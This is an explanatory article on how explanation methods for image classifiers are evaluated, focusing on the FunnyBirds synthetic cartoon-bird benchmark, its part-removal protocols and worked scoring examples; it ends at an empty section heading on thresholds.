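# Rendered 3D benchmarks for explainable AI: FunnyBirds and what synthetic data can show about real models

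## Why explanations are hard to check

Explainable AI is the study of why a trained machine-learning model gives the outputs it gives. Its main products are explanation methods, which identify the parts of an input, or the concepts, that a model's output depended on. Researchers have published dozens of these methods for image models, and different methods often give different answers for the same picture. Rendered 3D benchmarks are meant to help researchers find out which answers to believe. They consist of computer-generated images of artificial objects, and the designer controls everything in the scene. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced the best-known one, which uses cartoon birds. Researchers use cartoon birds to test tools meant for photographs and medical scans because of how the methods work and how the more obvious tests of them go wrong.

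### Classifiers and attribution maps

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "tiger cat". A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of coefficients, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network labels a large set of example images correctly. No programmer writes a rule for "goldfish", and nobody can find one just by reading the weights.

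The credit an explanation gives a feature can depend on whether it explains the logit or the probability. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a network adds two features and then squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. If the first feature is 100 and the second is 0, the first gets a credit of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets only 0.25, although neither has become weaker evidence. When credit is measured on the sum before squashing, which corresponds to the logit, the first feature gets 100 in both cases.

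An attribution map is an explanation that scores each pixel by its contribution to the model's output, usually to the logit of one chosen class. People mostly view it as a heat map laid over the image. Many methods compute the map from the gradient, which measures how fast the logit changes when a pixel changes slightly. Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, which gives a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if that pixel were set to zero.

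Estimates of this kind fail where the network's response has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show it with a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but at x = 2 the slope is zero, so Input×Gradient gives x no credit at all. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, begins at a baseline input x′, typically a black image, and accumulates the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input:

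IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The scores then add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference in output between the image and the baseline. In the toy network, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score for x is 2 × ½ = 1.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a coarser map. The last convolutional layer of a network outputs a stack of small grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class's logit with respect to the grid's values, adds the weighted grids together and keeps the positive values. In the VGG network, the resulting map has only 14 × 14 cells.

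Two further methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides random portions of the image many times and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability the network gave the masked image. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

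BagNet, B-cos networks and ProtoPNet, by contrast, have explanations built into their design. BagNet, introduced by Brendel and Bethge (2019) in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, classifies an image from small patches without regard to their arrangement, so anyone can trace each patch's effect on the result. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the correct class was among its top five predictions for 87.6% of images on ImageNet, the standard large collection of labeled photographs. B-cos networks force their weights to align with the input, which makes the regions that matter stand out. ProtoPNet compares patches of the image with prototypes and explains a decision by how similar they are.

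### Nothing to compare with

Anyone can see that Integrated Gradients gives the better answer for the toy network, because the whole network fits on one line. Real networks can't be checked this way. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out that anyone who already knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it. When Sundararajan and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients on a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, the map also marked pixels on the leaf. The network may use the leaf, or the method may be wrong, and the map would look the same in both cases.

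Explanations are hard to check because there is no ground truth, a reference answer to score them against. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of the term. It can refer to the rule that generated the labels (this picture counts as a flamingo because of the beak and the wings), or to the features that actually influence the trained model. A network can reach the right label from the wrong evidence, so the labeling rule doesn't reliably show which features the model uses.

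Researchers have tried to evaluate explanations without a reference to compare them with. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for explanations, in 41 families. They also cite several studies that found many of the popular metrics unreliable and unstable from one experiment to the next, and they attribute this largely to the lack of an external reference.

### Faithful or merely convincing

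Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that judging an explanation by whether it looks sensible measures the wrong property. It measures plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, rather than faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model relies on. FunnyBirds scores faithfulness under the name "correctness".

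An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that a plausible explanation can differ from a faithful one. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to separate wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. If this classifier labels a husky in snow a wolf, a faithful heat map would highlight the snow, even though that looks like a mistake. A heat map over the animal's face would look plausible but misrepresent how the classifier reached its answer. The researchers showed LIME's explanations to 27 graduate students. Beforehand, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue; afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

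Snow is a shortcut here, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the evidence the task is about. Ribeiro and colleagues planted this one, but shortcuts also arise by accident. They describe a medical case, cited earlier by Kaufman and colleagues, in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the label. An ID number is not evidence of anything in the patient's body, but a model could score well by using it, and because the correlation was also present in the validation data, the usual accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. Any visible mark that appears more often in images of one class than another could become a shortcut in the same way. A faithful explanation would expose the cue, while one tuned to please a doctor might hide it.

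The same reasoning rules out a popular automatic test, which scores an attribution map by how well it falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network recognizes the car partly by the road, a map that marks the road is right but loses points for marking an area outside the box.

People also cannot spot an unfaithful map by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a network trained on ImageNet with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, which destroyed what it had learned. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, hardly changed. In the Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient maps for a picture of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized,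 because both methods multiply by the input. The positive and negative signs in those maps had scrambled almost at once, but a viewer who sees the bird is reassured. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures that resembled some of the maps. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests, but passing shows only that a map depends on the model, not that it represents the model accurately.

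### Deleting pixels

Without a ground truth, researchers usually test an explanation by altering the image and measuring how the network's output changes. Petsiuk and colleagues use a version called deletion, which blanks out pixels in order of attribution score, highest first, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. If the highest-scoring pixels are the ones the network relies on, the probability should drop early, so a small area under the curve counts as good. The procedure needs no human judgment and works on any photograph.

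The test also has a serious flaw because a photograph with thousands of grey pixels scattered over it is out-of-domain, meaning that it resembles nothing in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that the score may drop simply because the network was never trained on such images. Altering an image can even introduce new evidence. In the reverse test, which reveals pixels step by step on a blank canvas, Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval revealed region may lead the classifier to label the image "balloon".

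Hooker and colleagues measured the size of this effect. A standard network, ResNet-50, classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, but the first network could not use it because the damaged pictures were too different from those it was trained on.

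### Retraining, and the shape of the hole

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests an explanation method by deleting the pixels it ranks highest from every training and test image, training new networks from scratch on the result, and measuring how much accuracy falls. A toy dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, shows why retraining matters. When the features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the useless ones at the top, deletion without retraining still made accuracy fall quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be deleted. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all seemed to work on three collections of photographs when tested without retraining, but with retraining they did no better than a random ranking of pixels.

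ROAR tests a retrained network, which is different from the one the explanation was about, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, so its results don't establish that those methods are useless. Suppose a bird's beak and its eye each suffice to identify the species, and the original network used only the beak. An explanation that marks the beak is then faithful. If the beak is deleted and the network is retrained, the new network learns to use the eye. Its accuracy holds up, so the faithful explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues test several levels of deletion to catch such redundancy, though accuracy may drop only once the last redundant feature is gone.

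A second problem lies in the holes themselves. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, ask the reader to imagine a task in which the object is either on the left or on the right of the picture, and the label is the side. A good attribution map marks the object, so deletion blanks out the object, and the retrained network can read the answer from the position of the blank. Accuracy never falls and the good map fails. In general terms, write C for the class, M for the mask (which pixels are gone) and x′ for the damaged image, and let I stand for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Then

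I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side governs how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test is meant to measure. The second is the class information in the shape of the mask, which the third can cancel. But if every deleted pixel has the same fill color, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and no longer offsets the second.

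The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. For one attribution method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. Their alternative, ROAD, fills each hole with a noisy blend of the neighboring pixels, which makes the mask much harder to detect. With the old fill, ranking eight attribution methods by deleting the most important pixels first gave an order unrelated to the one from deleting the least important first (a rank correlation of −0.01). With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61, and retraining made so little difference that they dropped it, which cut the computing time to under 1% of ROAR's.

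That is a real improvement, but a correlation of 0.61 still leaves plenty of room for disagreement. A 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent "blurriness bias". *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists two newer schemes, F-Fidelity and GOAR, that try to make the test more robust to out-of-domain images. Plain deletion is still in use. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) applies it to enormous images but warns that it can reward the shape of the removed region instead of its content. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) argues that these measures are too sensitive to arbitrary design choices for their rankings of methods to be trusted.

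### Building the image instead of damaging it

All these repairs start from a finished photograph. Removing a bird's beak from a photograph means replacing its pixels, and someone must decide what to replace them with. In a rendered scene, the beak is a separate object, so the designer can remove it and render the image again, showing whatever was behind it with the correct lighting. The designer can also include birds with missing parts in the training set, so that a beakless bird is in-domain at test time. The same network can then be used to compare every explanation method without retraining.

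Hesse and colleagues liken this to controlled laboratory research, in which the experimenter holds every variable fixed except the one of interest. As in a laboratory, that control makes the setting less natural. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), the same three researchers compare the main evaluation protocols. They credit FunnyBirds with matching its test images to its training images, avoiding leaks through the mask, and allowing fair comparison between different networks, but they mark it as lacking natural data. A method's score on rendered birds can be exact and still be a poor guide to its behavior on photographs, where the cues are messier and nobody chose them in advance.

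## How FunnyBirds builds its images

FunnyBirds is a classification task in which a network receives a picture of a cartoon bird and must identify which of 50 invented species it shows. Hesse and colleagues took inspiration from CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs that researchers often use to test explanation methods. Bird species are useful for this because they differ in parts that have ordinary names.

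### From parts to a picture

Every species combines five parts: a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings. Hesse and colleagues modeled 26 variants of these parts by hand in Blender, a 3D modeling program, changing the shape, the color or both: 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. A bird takes one variant of each part, so there are 4 × 3 × 4 × 9 × 6 = 2,592 possible birds. The 50 classes are a random draw from these, and the other 2,542 combinations never appear in the dataset as complete birds.

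FunnyBirds renders its scenes with Three.js, a JavaScript library for 3D graphics. The program starts with a neutral body and attaches the five parts of the chosen class. It then adds random background objects and picks a random viewpoint and lighting. Toon shading colors each surface in a few flat tones instead of a smooth gradient, which gives the birds their cartoon look. A point light, which shines outward from a single spot, adds shadows and some depth. Hesse and colleagues also tried realistic textures and photographic backgrounds, but dropped them because they hardly changed the measurements.

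The background objects are unrelated to the bird's species. They make the task harder and test whether explanation methods wrongly mark irrelevant objects as important. On an empty background, a map that vaguely marked everything that isn't blank would look reasonably good.

The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, each 256 × 256 pixels. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024) gives the number of test images as 5,000, which seems to be a slip. The test set is small because some explanation methods are slow. RISE, which needs many masked copies of every image, would take about 50 hours to process 2,500 images on one Nvidia A100, a data-center graphics card. As a check, Hesse and colleagues also rendered a test set of 2,500 images. The overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.009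 for each of the six combinations of network and explanation method they compared.

A human expert named the right species for 487 of the 500 test images (97.4%), so the images contain enough information to solve the task. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) counts 2,411 visible parts in these images, treating a pair of wings or eyes as one part. Each bird has five parts, which makes 2,500 in total, so about one part in 28 is hidden, presumably because the body or another part blocks the view. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, used a larger pool taken mostly from the training images. They calculate that even someone who never misjudged a part would name the right class for only 96% of the complete birds in that pool.

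### What counts as a part

Hesse and colleagues made the parts as small as they could while ensuring that each had its own ordinary word and was attached to the body. Requiring a word keeps the parts at the level at which people describe birds, such as "wing" rather than "the left third of the wing."

If every part attaches directly to the body, and the body is never removed, any part can be removed without leaving another one floating. A nostril has its own name, but it sits on the beak, so removing the beak would leave the nostril in midair. A network might then react to the strangeness of the image rather than to the missing beak.

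Every complete bird also has all five parts, so an image with a part missing never shows a complete bird of another species. If one species had no tail, removing the tail from a similar species could produce a valid picture of the tailless one, and the network would be right to change its answer.

Finally, an image of a bird with all its parts removed must contain no clues to the bird's species. Hesse and colleagues confirmed that nobody could classify such images better than by random guessing, which is right 2% of the time with 50 classes. If the background or lighting had correlated even weakly with the species, a network could have used it in place of the parts, and removing a beak would have seemed to matter less than it should.

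### Training on incomplete birds

In half of the training images, the generator removes a random number of the bird's five parts, from none to all, so that incomplete birds fall within the training distribution.

If each number of missing parts from zero to five is equally likely, five-sixths of that half, or 41.7% of the whole training set, should lack at least one part. Ngo and colleagues report 41%. On the same assumption, about 4,200 training images lack exactly one part, and about 830 of those lack the beak, or roughly 17 per class. Training therefore includes some of these birds, so they are not new to the model at test time. The same goes for every other combination of missing parts, including all five.

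Incomplete birds raise a labeling problem. Ngo and colleagues show a bird of class 3 whose tail is missing. Its other parts fit class 22 just as well, so neither label alone is right. FunnyBirds counts every class that has all the remaining parts as correct. Write V for the set of those classes and p_c for the probability the network gives class c. The training loss for the image, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

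L = −(1/|V|) × Σ_{c ∈ V} log p_c

where |V| is the number of classes in V. For a complete bird V has a single member and L is the usual classification loss. For an incomplete one, L is smallest when the network divides its probability equally among the compatible classes and gives nothing to the rest. The tailless bird should get one half for class 3 and one half for class 22. A bare body is compatible with all 50 classes, so each should get 2%.

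If the original label were kept, a network could predict the species of a featureless body only by memorizing the individual picture, perhaps by its background. Averaging the label over the compatible classes removes most of the benefit of memorizing.

This training prepares the network for birds with missing parts, so removing a part is an in-domain intervention in the standard dataset. Replacing a part mostly isn't, because giving a bird another species' tail, for example, usually produces one of the 2,542 combinations that no complete training bird has. None of the 50 classes is correct for a complete bird with such a combination, and the network has not been trained to give uncertain predictions for it.

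### How many parts a network needs

Five parts are more than anyone needs to tell 50 species apart, and simple counting gives the size of the surplus. Take one class and its tail. Of the 2,592 combinations, 288 have that tail. Setting the class itself aside leaves 287 out of 2,591, so among the other 49 classes the expected number with the same tail is

49 × 287/2,591 ≈ 5.4

Only 47 other combinations share both the tail and the wings, which lowers the expected number of matching classes to about 0.9. The expected number is about 0.2 for classes that share the tail, wings and beak, and about 0.06 for classes that share every part except the beak. On average, then, only about one class in 18 has another class that differs from it only in the beak.

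The same reasoning gives a ceiling on accuracy. A network that uses only some of the parts can't separate classes that agree on them, so at best it gets one class right in each group of lookalikes. Suppose the parts it uses can form M different combinations, each of which occurs in g = 2,592/M of the possible birds. The expected number of groups among 50 randomly drawn classes is then

M × [1 − C(2592 − g, 50)/C(2592, 50)]

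where C(n, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 things from n. Dividing by 50 gives the highest accuracy such a network could expect on complete birds, if all parts are visible and all classes are equally common.

| Parts the network uses | Other classes that match, on average | Highest expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tail | 5.4 | 18% |
| Tail and wings | 0.9 | 66% |
| Tail, wings and beak | 0.2 | 90% |
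| Everything except the tail | 0.15 | 93% |
| Everything except the beak | 0.06 | 97% |
| All five | 0 | 100% |

A network can therefore be right 97% of the time, about as often as the human expert, without using the beak. It can reach 90% with three of the five parts. Two networks with equal accuracy may use different parts, and neither the images nor the labels determine which. An explanation that leaves out the beak could be wrong, or it could accurately describe a network that doesn't use beaks.

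These figures are averages over all possible draws, and the actual 50 classes are a single draw. Chance alone would produce, on average, about 10 pairs of classes that differ in exactly one part. Ngo and colleagues point to one such pair in the real set, classes 10 and 24, which differ only in the wings. The wings are therefore indispensable for identifying birds of those two classes, though probably not for most others.

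Training on incomplete birds narrows this freedom somewhat. Several hundred training images should show a body with only a beak attached. A network that uses the beak can restrict its prediction to the dozen or so classes that have it, while one that ignores beaks has to spread its probability over all 50 and gets a higher loss. A well-trained network has therefore probably learned to recognize beaks. But it may still give the beak no weight when the other four parts are visible and are enough to identify the class.

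An experiment by Ngo and colleagues shows how far a network can exploit such redundancy. They trained a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts which variant of each part a bird has and then derives the class from those predictions. In each of three runs they withheld 10 of the 50 classes from training, but every variant still occurred in at least one remaining class. On birds from the familiar classes, the model identified each part correctly 94% to 99% of the time. On birds from the withheld classes, its accuracy fell to 81% for wings, 77% for eyes, 72% for beaks and 26% for tails.

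The tails were the same as before but appeared with new combinations of other parts. The model must have been inferring the tail largely from the rest of the bird. That works well on familiar classes, because the other four parts nearly always identify the species. Separate networks that each saw only cropped images of one part identified at least 98% correctly on the same withheld classes, so the parts were easy enough to recognize.

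This model had an unusual incentive to guess, because its training labels named all five parts even for birds that lacked some of them. Ngo and colleagues therefore retrained it on visible parts only, and discarded its predictions about any part that a separate network couldn't locate. When its part predictions for a bird from a withheld class pointed to a single class, its answer was wrong 93% of the time before these changes and 60% afterwards. These percentages don't apply directly to an ordinary FunnyBirds classifier, which learns only classes and doesn't have to name parts, but such a classifier has the same surplus of cues available.

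### Part masks and the code

Each image comes with a part map, a second picture of the same size in which each part is marked in a flat color. The beak is yellow and the tail is blue. *FunnyBirds Framework* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), a code repository for researchers testing their own explanation methods, lists the exact values. The two eyes are (255, 255, 253) and (255, 255, 254), colors that a program can distinguish but a viewer can't tell apart. The feet and wings follow the same scheme, so a researcher can treat the wings as one part or two. The standard evaluation reports one value for both wings.

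The renderer tracks which object produced each pixel, so the part maps are exact and nobody has to outline parts by hand. The render settings also record which variants each bird has, and *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* takes its labels for all 26 variants directly from them.

The images take up about 1.6 GB, and trained copies of three standard networks can be downloaded separately. Since October 2023 the main repository has also included the rendering code, so users can make their own images, choosing the parts, camera position, lighting, and background objects independently of one another. To test whether a network's answer depends on the viewing angle, a user can keep the bird fixed and move only the camera. Users can also introduce a shortcut by placing a particular object next to one species more often than next to the others.

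The code has changed, which matters when comparing published results. Opłatek and colleagues found an error in the code that evaluates ProtoPNet, a prototype-based network, and correcting it raised some of that network's scores sharply. In March 2025, Hesse and colleagues added more explanation methods and kept a version with only the methods from their paper in a separate branch.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, used the generator to eliminate the redundancy. They were studying concept activation vectors, directions in a network's internal activations that each stand for one concept, and needed to know for certain which concept a network used. They rendered a new set with 10 classes, each defined by a single part. Four classes have a yellow beak of a particular shape. The other six each have a different combination of two wing shapes and three wing colors,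 so neither shape nor color alone is enough to identify the class. The generator picks the remaining parts at random for each image. A network that classifies these birds well has to use the defining part, because nothing else in the picture predicts the label.

Choosing parts at random also solves the problem with replacement. To remove a concept, Pahde and colleagues swap the defining part for another variant, for example one yellow beak for a differently shaped yellow beak, and leave the rest of the bird unchanged. Their training images contain many combinations of parts, so the altered bird looks like any other. However, their task is simpler than the original, with 5,000 training images and one decisive cue per class. A network trained on it never has to combine evidence from several body parts, so the 50-class version is a harder test for an explanation method.

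## Scoring an explanation by removing parts

A program can remove the beak from a FunnyBirds image, run the network again and measure how far the logit of the bird's class falls. An explanation of the same prediction may be a heat map, a set of marked patches or a list of similar training images, none of which is directly comparable to a logit drop. The benchmark therefore converts every explanation into statements about the bird's five parts.

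### Two interface functions

Hesse and colleagues do the conversion with interface functions. PI, short for part importance, gives each part a number. P lists the parts that are important according to the explanation. The scoring rules, or protocols, use only these outputs, so the same protocol can score very different kinds of explanation.

For an attribution map, PI adds up the pixel scores inside each part. The part map supplies each part's outline, which the program first widens by two pixels on every side to include its edges. P lists every part whose sum is more than t% of the map's total. Suppose a map puts 0.35 of its total on the wings, 0.30 on the beak, 0.20 on the tail, 0.10 on the eyes and 0.05 on the feet. If t is 8, P lists every part except the feet.

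Hesse and colleagues treat LIME's output as a picture in which each pixel is either marked or unmarked. P includes a part if at least t% of the part's pixels are marked. PI is undefined because the marks have no magnitude.

In ProtoPNet, each prototype has a similarity score, which measures how closely an image patch matches it, and a weight that connects it to the class. Each pixel inside the prototype's bounding box gets the score multiplied by the weight, and each pixel outside gets zero. PI sums these values over the part's pixels and all prototypes of the class. P lists a part if at least t% of its pixels fall inside the boxes.

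### Where the conversion is arbitrary

Some of the choices in defining these functions could easily have been different. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single correct way to define them, and they advise caution when comparing explanations of different types.

PI adds up the pixel scores in a part and doesn't divide by the part's size. If a wing covers 2,000 pixels with a score of 0.001 each, its sum is 2. A beak of 200 pixels with a score of 0.005 each has a sum of 1, so it ranks below the wing even though its average score is five times higher. *SIC* (2025), which introduces a classifier that explains its decisions by similarity to training images, suggests this as a possible reason for the classifier's middling correctness score.

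Summing is the better choice for Integrated Gradients because the method's scores add up to the total change in output, so a part's sum is its share of that change. Removing the part also takes away all its pixels at once. Grad-CAM's values don't add up this way, so the case for summing them is weaker.

Widening the outlines also favors small parts. A square part 10 pixels across grows to 14 pixels, which nearly doubles its area, while the area of one 60 pixels across grows by only 14%.

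The signs of the importance scores also affect how parts are ranked. The documentation for the benchmark's code, by Hesse and colleagues, gives a sample output in which the tail has an importance of 0.32, the eyes −0.04, the wings and feet about −0.50 each and the beak −1.25. The beak is the least important part in this output, but ranking by absolute value would make it the most important.

The benchmark discards information that LIME provides. One could sum the coefficients of its linear model for each part, much as one does with the scores of an attribution map, but the benchmark uses only the picture of which regions are marked. LIME therefore gets a zero, which stands for a missing value, on both protocols that need PI.

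The choice for ProtoPNet has drawn the most criticism. Opłatek and colleagues show a prototype whose bounding box covers almost the whole bird, although the similarity is concentrated in a small area. The box gives the eyes an importance of 333, while the underlying similarity map gives them 0. They propose summing the similarity maps instead, each multiplied by its class weight. With the same network and corrected code, this raised the single-deletion score from 0.75 to 0.83 and lowered the preservation-check score from 0.91 to 0.84. The differences therefore come entirely from how the researchers read the network's explanation.

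Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, use another version for ProtoFM, a prototype-based classifier built on top of a large pretrained vision model. Write h_n for how strongly prototype n is present in the image, W_dn for its weight for class d, and A_in for how strongly the network assigns image location i to that prototype. The importance of location i for class d is

PI(i, d) = Σ_n W_dn × h_n × A_in / Σ_j A_jn

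This spreads each prototype's contribution to the logit, W_dn × h_n, over the image in proportion to the assignments. The values for all locations add up to the logit of class d, so the sum over a part has the same clear meaning as it does for Integrated Gradients.

### Single deletion, worked on one bird

The single deletion protocol (SD) measures correctness, the benchmark's name for faithfulness. The program removes each part in turn, records how far the logit falls, and checks whether PI ranks the parts in the same order. This ground truth describes the trained model, since the drops come from running it.

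In the formulas that follow, N is the number of test images, x_n is one of them and e_n is its explanation. Hesse and colleagues use one symbol, f, for both the logit and the predicted class. *ConEx* (2026), a recent paper that evaluates a new explanation method with the same protocols, separates the two, and so do the formulas here: f(x) is the logit of the target class and f̂(x) is the class the network predicts. The score is

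SD = 1/2 + (1/2N) × Σ_n ρ(PI(e_n), f(x_n) − {f(x_n without part p)})

The braces hold five logits, one for each removed part. The symbol ρ stands for the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. For five parts without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − Σd²/20

where d is the difference between a part's two ranks. Take the map described above, and suppose that removing the parts gives these logit drops:

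| Part | Logit drop | Rank | Summed attribution | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 4.0 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| Tail | 3.0 | 2 | 0.20 | 3 | 1 |
| Wings | 2.5 | 3 | 0.35 | 1 | 4 |
| Eyes | 1.0 | 4 | 0.10 | 4 | 0 |
| Feet | 0.2 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 6/20 = 0.7. The bird's score is (1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.85. The map's only mistake is ranking the wings first instead of third.

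Hesse and colleagues rescale the correlation so that every protocol's score runs from 0 to 1, which makes the scores easy to misread. A score of 0.5 means that the explanation's ranking has no relation to the network's behavior. The original correlation is 2 × score − 1. The best single-deletion score in the original comparison, 0.79, corresponds to a correlation of 0.58, and a score of 0.55 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.1.

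A random ordering of five parts has a correlation of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaged over 500 birds, the score of a method that ordered the parts at random would almost always fall between 0.48 and 0.52. For a single bird, swapping two parts that are next to each other in the ranking changes the score by 0.05 whether their logit drops differ by 2 or by 0.01, because the correlation uses only the order. An explanation can therefore lose points for misordering parts that matter almost equally. The protocol also assumes that each part contributes independently, which Hesse and colleagues say may not be true of the real network.

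### Four protocols for completeness

An explanation is complete if it includes everything the prediction depended on. Four protocols measure this, all using P, the list of important parts.

The controlled synthetic data check (CSDC) uses the definitions of the 50 species. For each class, the program finds the minimal sets of parts that suffice to tell it from every other class. Call these sets S_1, S_2 and so on. The score is the share of a sufficient set that the explanation covers, taking whichever set gives the best result:

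CSDC = (1/N) × Σ_n max_i |P(e_n) ∩ S_i| / |S_i|

Suppose the tail and wings are enough to identify a species, and so are the tail, beak and eyes. An explanation that lists the tail and beak covers half of the first set and two-thirds of the second, so it scores two-thirds, the higher of the two. These sufficient sets describe the labeling rule, but Hesse and colleagues argue that a network with nearly perfect accuracy must use at least one of them, and they leave out the images it misclassifies. But an explanation gets full credit for covering any sufficient set, even if the network used a different one.

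The preservation check (PC) asks whether the listed parts are enough for the network. The program removes every part that is not on the list and counts how often the prediction stays the same:

PC = (1/N) × Σ_n [f̂(x_n with only the listed parts) = f̂(x_n)]

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. In the deletion check (DC) the program removes the listed parts instead, and the prediction should change:

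DC = (1/N) × Σ_n [f̂(x_n without the listed parts) ≠ f̂(x_n)]

With t set to 8, the example map lists the wings, beak, tail and eyes. The preservation check passes if the network still recognizes the bird without its feet, and the deletion check passes if the network changes its answer when only the feet are left. Both altered images are in-domain.

Because a bird has more cues than are needed to identify it, the deletion check is the stricter of the two checks for short lists. An explanation that lists only the beak will usually fail if the network can use the other parts, because only about one species in 18 has a lookalike that differs from it in the beak alone. To pass, a list generally has to include enough parts that the remaining ones no longer identify the bird.

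### An explanation that marks everything

An explanation that lists everything in the image scores very well on these three protocols. It covers every sufficient set, so CSDC is 1. The preservation check removes nothing, so the prediction can't change and PC is 1. The deletion check leaves a bare body, so the network can only guess and its prediction changes about 98% of the time.

Hesse and colleagues introduced distractibility (D) to penalize such explanations. The program removes each bird part and each background object individually and counts it as unimportant if the target logit drops by less than 5%. Write U_n for the set of unimportant things in image n. The score is

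D = 1 − (1/N) × Σ_n |P(e_n) ∩ U_n| / |U_n|

so it is high when the explanation leaves unimportant things out. For this protocol, P covers the background objects as well as the bird's parts. If the example bird has a logit of 12, the cutoff is 0.6. Removing the feet costs only 0.2, so the feet are unimportant and an explanation that lists them loses points, while the eyes, at 1.0, count as important.

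A weakness of the 5% rule is that adding the same constant to all 50 logits moves the cutoff but leaves every probability unchanged. If 12 were added to each logit, the bird's logit would be 24 and the cutoff 1.2, so the eyes would count as unimportant even though the network's predictions would be the same.

The completeness score is the average of two numbers: D, and the mean of the other three protocols. The arrangement resembles precision and recall, two standard measures of a search, one of which falls when the search returns too much and the other when it misses too much. Simple cases show what the combined score can detect:

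| What the explanation lists | CSDC | PC | DC | D | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the background | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| All five parts and no background | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The last row assumes an image in which ten background objects and two bird parts are unimportant, and the explanation wrongly lists 2 of these 12 as important. A plain silhouette of the bird would give this result and a completeness score of about 0.9, even though it contains no information about the network. A high completeness score therefore shows that an explanation separates the bird from the background, but it is much weaker evidence that the explanation identifies the right parts.

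Real methods fail in both directions. Turbé and colleagues tested ProtoViT, a prototype-based network whose explanations for FunnyBirds involve 504 prototypes on average. It scored at least 0.93 on CSDC, PC and DC but only 0.40 on D. PIP-Net, which uses about two prototypes per image, scored 0.93 on D and no more than 0.45 on the others. Their completeness scores are close, at 0.68 and 0.61, so the separate protocol scores are more useful for seeing that their faults are opposite.

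### Setting the threshold

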